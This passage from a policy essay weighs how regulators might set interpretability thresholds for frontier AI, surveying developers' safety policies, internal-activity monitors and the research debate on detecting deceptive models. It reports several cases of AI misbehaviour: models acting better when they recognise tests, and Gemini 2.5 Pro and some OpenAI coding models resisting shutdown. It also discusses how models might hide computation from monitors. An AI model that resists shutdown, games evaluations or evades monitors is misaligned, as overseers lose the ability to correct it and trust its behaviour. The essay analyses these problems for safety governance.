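| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | No |
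| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend equally strong protections to more uses and identify the most worrying routes to a weapon | The same kind of argument, covering well-resourced attackers | No |
| Plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that models will not do this | No |
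| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Alignment assessments that use interpretability, plus better security, monitoring and testing of safeguards | Strong arguments about misuse, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals | Only in Anthropic's own plan |

The plan in the last row calls for assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". What counts as meaningful is a matter of judgement, and a developer could meet that standard while understanding only a tiny share of the model.

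Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations call for evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. They also call for very high standards of evidence once models can do much of the research behind a risk assessment, because the models might manipulate that research. This is close to Hubinger's reason for wanting a test of understanding, but Anthropic lets developers choose their own evidence. I think that is defensible because the available measures compare poorly across models. But it means two developers could reach opposite conclusions from similar evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

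#### A trigger that is hard to define

Anthropic has also had trouble defining the capability in the last row, and revised the definition in April and July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles, automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and further acceleration seems likely.

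The July revision clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress does not meet the second condition, however much AI contributes to it. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, but AI tools double it back to normal. The threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't indicate. A regulator who wanted to know how dangerous the models were might set a different threshold.

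#### When Anthropic would wait

Even a precise interpretability requirement would have little effect if a developer could fail it and carry on. The 2023 promise to pause did not depend on competitors. By 2025, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another company passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold:

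- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The second commitment uses other developers' models for comparison instead of Anthropic's previous model. But it concerns overall risk reduction, so a competitor's better understanding of its own models would matter only if it affected risk. Anthropic says it might also pause in other circumstances.

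The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether its risk assessment is adequate. The company must get an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee it requests one, or if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

### The goal for October 2026

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. Anthropic describes them as public goals against which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments. In the roadmap of May 2026, Anthropic set a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", with a target of 1 October. (The constitution is Anthropic's published description of how it wants Claude to behave.)

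The goal included alignment assessments that would incorporate findings from interpretability research. Anthropic also promised to test its assessment methods on intentionally misaligned models, as researchers do in auditing games. On 19 October, Anthropic reported the results and retired the goal in its current form:

| Promise | Outcome reported on 19 October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Done |
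| Check training data systematically against the constitution | Checked a representative sample, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely |
| Use interpretability findings in alignment assessments | Interpretability had become an important part of the method |
| Test the methods on intentionally misaligned models | Done and published, but less extensively than intended |

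Anthropic's promise about interpretability required it to use a method, but not to reach any particular level of understanding. Anthropic could arguably have kept the promise by including in its assessment one interesting feature, found after researchers had explained 1 per cent of a model, or the results of a nearly complete explanation. Amodei's aim of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 would have been much more demanding, but it is not among the roadmap's goals.

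Anthropic's goal could have set a fixed detection rate for the tests on misaligned models, such as finding the flaw in at least 90 per cent of them. Showing this with reasonable confidence would take about 30 independent cases without a miss, so the number of tests matters as well as the results. Anthropic did this testing less extensively than it had intended.

Another goal in the same roadmap shows that Anthropic can set a measurable standard. Anthropic promised to build an automated system that would attack its safeguards more effectively than the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses. It compared the two on eight questions about biological weapons, across three generations of safeguards. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic designed and judged the test itself, but the system could have failed to meet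 the goal.

An interpretability goal could work in the same way. Anthropic could give one group of auditors tools that look inside the model, limit another group to conversation and other outside methods, and require the first group to find more planted flaws. The first group might well find fewer, since the most successful tool in AuditBench worked from outside the model. Anthropic would learn more about the value of its tools from such a result than from simply having used them.

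#### What remains of the commitment

Anthropic says it retired the goal so that it could reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment. It had earlier said it would try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve them. The shortfall in testing raises suspicion, but most of the work happened, and dropping a data check that found nothing new seems reasonable.

For now, the only replacement is a plan to keep updating the constitution. Anthropic still expects to consistently run systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate large research teams, which it thinks could happen as early as the start of 2027.

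Version 3.4 of the scaling policy includes interpretability in Anthropic's plan for that threshold, but according to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The roadmap goal is gone, so the explicit reference to interpretability summarises a goal that Anthropic no longer has. The company may well continue the work, as it says interpretability is now important to its assessments, but outsiders have no dated goal to check it against.

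### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic reports that all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an early example of how this evidence can help. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was hard to interpret. When researchers suppressed internal features connected with fake or suspicious scenarios, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

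Conversation alone could not have separated the two explanations so directly. The experiment gives anyone deciding whether to release a model a reason to discount good test results. But it investigates one suspected problem and doesn't produce a value of U(M) for the whole model, and another developer could not use it to find out whether its own model was better or worse understood.

A rule that system cards must contain interpretability evidence would be easy to satisfy. A stronger rule could require developers to repeat the same experiment on each new model and report how many planted flaws inspectors found and missed. Readers could then at least compare each model with the previous one, even before anyone had agreed on a pass mark.

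### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has come close to adopting "keep pace" as a principle. It writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its "ability to understand, align, and secure" its models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities. The document doesn't specify how far ahead, or how to measure understanding.

OpenAI does describe where it would apply such a principle. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access. During research, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model because it is less certain that the model is aligned. It also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. A weakness in one kind of protection can be acceptable if others compensate,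 so poor understanding of a model would not necessarily prevent it from moving to the next stage.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new complexity. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

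A developer that had to update its safety case during training could stop a run before the release decision if its understanding of the model got worse. It would still have to decide how large a decline would justify stopping.

OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its High and Critical capability levels, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said in August that it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act, though this may not produce better understanding.

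#### A monitor that reads internal activity

OpenAI requires classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a classifier detects something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

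The monitoring requirement covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. When OpenAI concluded in August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

This rule about model internals depends on the model's capability, but it isn't an interpretability threshold, because a classifier can learn that a pattern of activity tends to accompany misbehaviour without anyone knowing what the pattern represents or how the model produces it. The 30-minute targets are measurable, but they concern speed. To make the rule a detection threshold, OpenAI could insert known examples of misbehaviour and cap the share that the monitoring system misses, with a lower cap for more capable models.

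#### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties precautions to capability. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which its internal safety councils may review. One concern in the 2025 versions was a model that could reason about how to undermine human control. The company proposed automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning as an initial safeguard. It recognised that this would not be enough once a model could do such reasoning in ways that monitors cannot follow, and described further safeguards as a subject of research.

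Interpretability would be an obvious candidate at that point. The framework therefore identifies a capability that might make interpretability necessary, but it doesn't specify how much interpretability would be enough.

### What the laws add

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, companies' safety frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. It is therefore not very surprising that these laws share the frameworks' main omission.

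California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and review whether those safeguards are adequate. The law lets developers choose their own thresholds and sets no minimum for interpretability.

California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish. If a developer's framework said that inspectors must find 90 per cent of planted flaws before release, the state could penalise the developer for not following it. This gives a voluntary number some legal force, but it also gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to leave the number out. It also matters which document contains the number, since Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a compliance document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

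New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely. Like California's law, the act relies on developers' own safety frameworks and doesn't specify how well they must understand their models.

Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice have to consider a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk, but the Code doesn't specify how much explainability is enough.

Anthropic has proposed stronger legislation. The framework it published in June (Anthropic, 2026) would require frontier developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, and publish the results. It would also give a government agency the authority to act on the results. The agency could use that authority to enforce an interpretability threshold if a later law set one.

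In October, Anthropic's roadmap included two more proposals. The first, due on 15 December 2026, is to cover the funding of independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, their access to models and information, and the protection of their independence. Evaluators with enough access could measure U(M) themselves, or at least repeat some of the developer's measurements, so the access rules could matter a great deal for any future threshold.

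The second project, due on 15 January 2027, concerns the pace of AI development. Anthropic worries that automated research could make progress outpace safety measures, and promises to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. Anthropic doesn't mention interpretability in its short descriptions of the two projects, but any rule that slows development until safety measures catch up will need some way to measure whether they have caught up.

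## The three designs applied to the same models

Suppose a developer builds three models, each more capable than the last. All the numbers here are invented. Model A has 10 million features, and researchers have explained 80 per cent of them. Model B has 50 million features with 82 per cent explained, and model C has 250 million with 83 per cent explained. The three designs give these results:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
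|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Features explained | 8 million | 41 million | 207.5 million |
| Features unexplained | 2 million | 9 million | 42.5 million |
| Fixed threshold of 80% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Threshold of 80%, 90% or 95%, by level | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| No decline in the share explained | No predecessor | Pass | Pass |
| No growth in the number unexplained | No predecessor | Fail | Fail |

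The fixed threshold passes all three models. Raising it slightly, to 81 per cent, makes the result worse because the regulator would then block only A, the weakest model. A fails because coverage rises a little with capability in this sequence. If coverage fell instead, the same threshold would block the strongest models first. Nobody has measured how coverage changes across a series of frontier models, so a regulator cannot know in advance which models a fixed threshold would block.

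B misses the capability-indexed threshold by 8 points and C misses it by 12. For the models to pass, researchers would have to explain another 4 million features in B and 30 million in C, probably including many of the rarest. Even then, the number of unexplained features would grow from one model to the next, reaching 5 million in B and 12.5 million in C. The share of features that may go unexplained halves at each level, which is appropriate if the harm doubles each time. If the harm rose tenfold at each level instead, C would need 99.8 per cent. If testers underestimated C and put it in level 1, it would pass with the 83 per cent it already has.

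Whether B and C pass the predecessor comparison depends on whether it uses the share or the number of features. C has 26 times as many explained features as A and 21 times as many unexplained ones, so the developer and a critic could each cite a true figure to support their case.

A second developer's researchers explain 95 per cent of the features in its level 1 model and 93 per cent in its level 2 model. The newer model easily passes the fixed threshold and also meets the 90 per cent requirement for its level. Only the no-decline rule blocks it. Yet the same rule allowed model B, which is equally capable and has 18 per cent of its features unexplained, compared with 7 per cent for the blocked model.

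A rule that let each model score up to 3 per cent below its predecessor would pass the second developer's new model, because the minimum would be about 92 per cent. But the unexplained share has grown from 5 to 7 per cent, an increase of two-fifths. A new training method may have produced something the tools cannot interpret, which would be worth investigating even in a model that people understand unusually well.

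These results also assume a measure that gives models fairly high scores. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of autoencoders for GPT-4, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the strongest measures researchers can think of score every existing technique at exactly zero. On such a measure, all three models would fail the fixed and capability-indexed thresholds, but B and C would pass the no-decline rule because their scores would not have dropped.

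### What each design rewards

Gao says researchers use weaker measures because the strongest ones give scores of zero, and nobody wants to publish results that look no more impressive than earlier ones. A threshold would give developers a financial reason to prefer weak measures too. They would want a measure that gives high scores under a fixed or capability-indexed threshold, and one whose scores rarely fall from one model to the next under a predecessor comparison.

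A capability-indexed threshold also gives developers a reason to argue about how to measure capability. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that it could help pace AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model has had only pretraining. A threshold based on base-model perplexity would miss any capability added by later training, so a developer could get a more capable model without facing a stricter requirement by shifting spending from pretraining to later training.

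A capability-indexed threshold also encourages developers to hide how capable a model is, while a no-decline rule encourages them to hide how well they understand it. The second developer broke the no-decline rule only because it had reported 95 per cent for its old model. If its researchers had stopped at 90 per cent, the new model's 93 per cent would have counted as progress. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people who expect this year's result to become next year's minimum have a reason to do less well this year. An outside tester could reduce the problem by measuring each model as thoroughly as possible when it comes out.

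A fixed threshold gives developers less reason to hide a model's capability, but no reason to exceed the minimum. A developer with 83 per cent coverage gains nothing under the rule by reaching 84, and can put off further interpretability research until a new model falls short. A capability-indexed threshold gives it a reason to start that research earlier, or to delay a more capable model until the research is ready, which is the purpose of the design.

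In principle, a capability-indexed threshold also gives developers of the most capable models the strongest reason to build them differently, because the last few points of coverage are the hardest to get from an ordinary model. Gao's group trains small models whose parts have few connections, and can explain some of their behaviours with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. A well-known 2022 explanation of a roughly similar behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, each with 64 channels. But Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough at the frontier. If so, developers may lobby against a strict threshold instead of redesigning their models.

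A no-decline rule may even discourage such designs, because a developer that built one exceptionally interpretable model would have to make every later model at least as interpretable, including those meant for different jobs.

### Combining the designs

A regulator could apply all three designs together, with a fixed minimum of 80 per cent, a threshold of 80, 90 or 95 per cent depending on capability level, and a check for decline. The minimum would add nothing in this example, because the capability-indexed threshold never falls below 80 per cent. It would matter if that threshold were close to zero for very weak models, because a powerful model that hid its abilities would still have to reach 80 per cent. But C would pass at 80 per cent too, so the minimum would help only if the regulator set it higher, which would also block harmless models.

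The decline check is more useful as a reason to investigate a model than as a reason to block it. The second developer would have to find out why its coverage fell from 95 to 93 per cent, and could release the model if the explanation was harmless. The check would also give an early warning. A model whose coverage fell from 97 to 91 per cent at level 2 would still be just above its threshold, but the developer would need to know the cause before trying to reach 95 per cent at level 3.

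Each added test also gives an acceptable model another chance to fail by mistake. Such mistakes do less harm if the decline check is changed to trigger an investigation.

A more serious weakness is that all three tests use the same measure of understanding. Suppose the developer of model C trains a smaller autoencoder, counts only the features it finds, and reports 96 per cent coverage. C then passes the minimum, the capability-indexed threshold and the decline check because of one bad measurement. The regulator needs evidence from a different source to protect against this.

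### Interpretability as one method among several

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that developers should rely on several imperfect methods. He expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to provide highly reliable safeguards for AI far more intelligent than people, at least with current research approaches. (He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.)

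Nanda argues that it is much easier to find evidence of deception than to show that there is none. Researchers who find nothing may have missed it, and he asks whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model to be sure. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy rules and special cases alongside their clearer structure. He guesses that deception would be in the clearer part, but he isn't certain. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to organise its computation so that particular tools cannot read it.

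He is less confident about how far the field could eventually get, because large numbers of AI researchers might find much better methods.

One commenter replied that a developer who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part, leaving out the rest and any deceptive mechanism in it. But another commenter pointed out that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they address. According to a further reply, a reconstruction can carry hidden information in the exact strength of each feature, even when the labels look right. The remaining model might also be much less capable, as GPT-4 was when OpenAI replaced the activity at just one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction.

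Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth investing in. It can add useful information even if it is no more accurate than other methods, provided it tends to make different mistakes. Suppose interpretability tools and behavioural tests each miss 40 per cent of flaws. If the misses are independent, the two methods together miss 16 per cent. If they miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 40 per cent. A regulator who wanted to give credit for using several methods would therefore have to test them on the same planted flaws and count how many every method missed.

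#### The case for pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. It now chooses practical problems that bear on safety and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is the experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which raised the model's misbehaviour rate from zero to about 8 per cent in Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The most effective method used a single direction in the model's activity, calculated from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

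The researchers got this result while understanding very little of the model. It would have counted for almost nothing toward a coverage threshold, but it was probably more useful for deciding whether to release Sonnet 4.5 than a few more points of coverage would have been.

The team also criticises the kind of score a coverage threshold would use. It spent much of 2024 trying to improve sparse autoencoders and judged its progress largely by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity. In hindsight, it couldn't say how small the error had to be or what a given error meant for practical tasks. This is a serious objection to the 80 per cent in the example, because nobody knows what an inspector could do at 80 per cent but not at 75. Scott Alexander's overview *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* similarly reports that maps of features generally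 failed to beat simpler methods at practical jobs such as detecting lies.

Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted being shut down while it worked through a set of maths problems, which looked like a desire for self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. (Some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.)

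A threshold based on practical tasks would have its own problems. The team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only a model that writes "I should lie now", while missing strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the new approach but warns that the harder researchers optimise for any task, the less it may reflect the goal it stands for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further, arguing that improving task scores tends to displace the attempt to understand the model. A regulator who tied release decisions to the scores would make both problems worse.

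In a companion article, Google DeepMind's team says that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. It therefore prefers to investigate whether a particular harmful action was malicious rather than try to prove a whole model is safe. A regulator could adopt this approach by letting interpretability evidence block a release but never justify one. Developers would then have a reason not to look hard, so someone else would have to choose the incidents and decide how thoroughly to investigate them.

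#### The defence of ambitious interpretability

Gao thinks people have given up on full understanding too early. He compares behavioural experiments to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger can show all at once that the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Similarly, understanding a model's mechanism could help developers distinguish a scheming model from an honest one when their behaviour looks the same. It should also help them predict when a safety method will stop working. A method that works for unknown reasons might fail without warning in the next model.

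This is a good reason to fund the research, but a weaker one to require its results now. Gao himself says that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible. A commenter on his post thinks it is, because fully answering even one question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. Another commenter defends the ambitious approach because it may be harder for models to evade. If developers keep changing a model until a simple detector stops raising alarms, they may train the model to evade it, whereas a deeper understanding could let them fix the cause.

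New findings have made the ambitious approach look more promising. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. One famous neuron in an image model responds to both animal faces and the fronts of cars. This looked like an arbitrary mixture of concepts, but Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes.

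Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi reports that the essay's preliminary figure for Qwen3-32B, a much more recent model, is about 90 per cent. Cammarata also says that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If so, coverage could rise with size, as it does from A to C.

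The 90 per cent figure measures something different from the invented level 2 threshold, though it looks high enough to meet it. thezvi warns that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't directly comparable either, despite the apparent jump. Identifying a neuron's main meaning also doesn't explain what it does in combination with others. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. A regulator who had written a percentage of autoencoder features into law would now have to decide whether interpreted neurons count, which illustrates why Hubinger wanted a standard that doesn't prescribe a method.

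In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball of OpenAI imagines that solving interpretability would allow something like a near-perfect brain scan of a model in use. But he cautions that Cammarata may be wrong about what his discovery means, even if the discovery is real. He also quotes Chris Olah's worry that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If so, a developer could do everything possible and still never reach 95 per cent.

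### When other evidence can fill the gap

Behavioural evidence can make up for low coverage when the tests are hard for the model to fool. If a weak model cannot tell a test from ordinary use and cannot plan a deception, thousands of realistic trials without a serious failure may be better evidence of its safety than a partial list of its features. Blocking such a model because researchers had explained only 70 per cent of it would achieve little.

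This reasoning can fail, as it would have for Sonnet 4.5. A rule that let good test results compensate for low coverage would have given the model full credit for a misbehaviour rate of zero, when the rate was about 8 per cent with its test awareness suppressed. The 8 per cent may not be exact, because the suppression was partial and changing a model's activity can have side effects. Still, a regulator should check whether a model recognises its tests before accepting good behaviour as a substitute for understanding the model.

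The amount of permitted substitution can follow from a limit on the combined miss rate. If interpretability and behavioural tests miss flaws independently, the combined rate is their two miss rates multiplied together. Suppose the regulator allows 10 per cent at level 1, 1 per cent at level 2 and 0.1 per cent at level 3:

| Level | Combined limit | Interpretability may miss, if behavioural tests always miss 20% | Behavioural tests miss, if models get better at recognising them | Interpretability may then miss |
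|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 90% | 0.11% |

The combined limit falls, so the interpretability requirement becomes stricter even if behavioural tests stay equally good. If the tests also get worse, they can make up for less missing interpretability. At level 3 in the last two columns, good behaviour barely loosens the requirement. This supports letting behavioural evidence replace less interpretability as models become more capable, particularly when the concern is deception. The case is weaker for faults a model has no reason to hide, such as misreading a medical chart, because testers can still find those by checking its answers.

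However, the table assumes that interpretability can keep improving while behavioural tests decline. A model that gets better at fooling testers may also get better at hiding its computation, and the two methods may start to miss the same flaws. Reducing the credit for behavioural tests would then put more weight on evidence that is equally unreliable. A regulator should therefore base the reduction on auditing games at each capability level, using models trained to hide from both kinds of inspection, rather than on a general belief that interpretability is safer.

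Restricting what the model can do is a different kind of substitute, because it limits the harm from a missed flaw. Researchers in AI control design these restrictions to work even if the model is trying to cause harm, for example by having a trusted program check its actions. But a developer may remove the restrictions after release to make the product more useful, so any looser interpretability requirement should apply only while they remain in place.

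Developers may also want to use an earlier model they have already checked to inspect a new one. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that if people get the early stages right, they can be fairly confident that a system isn't sabotaging them, and perhaps more confident in the next generation. He immediately added, "Or maybe not." If the earlier model was deceptive, its approval of the new one couldn't be trusted, so developers would also need to test whether the earlier model reports planted flaws.

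Even combined, these methods may not meet a very strict limit. For AI far more intelligent than people, Nanda sees three choices: not creating it, relying on less powerful automated researchers to find better methods first, or deploying it without fully reliable safeguards. A regulator who kept the limit at 0.1 per cent would rule out the third, and might have to keep such a model off the market indefinitely.
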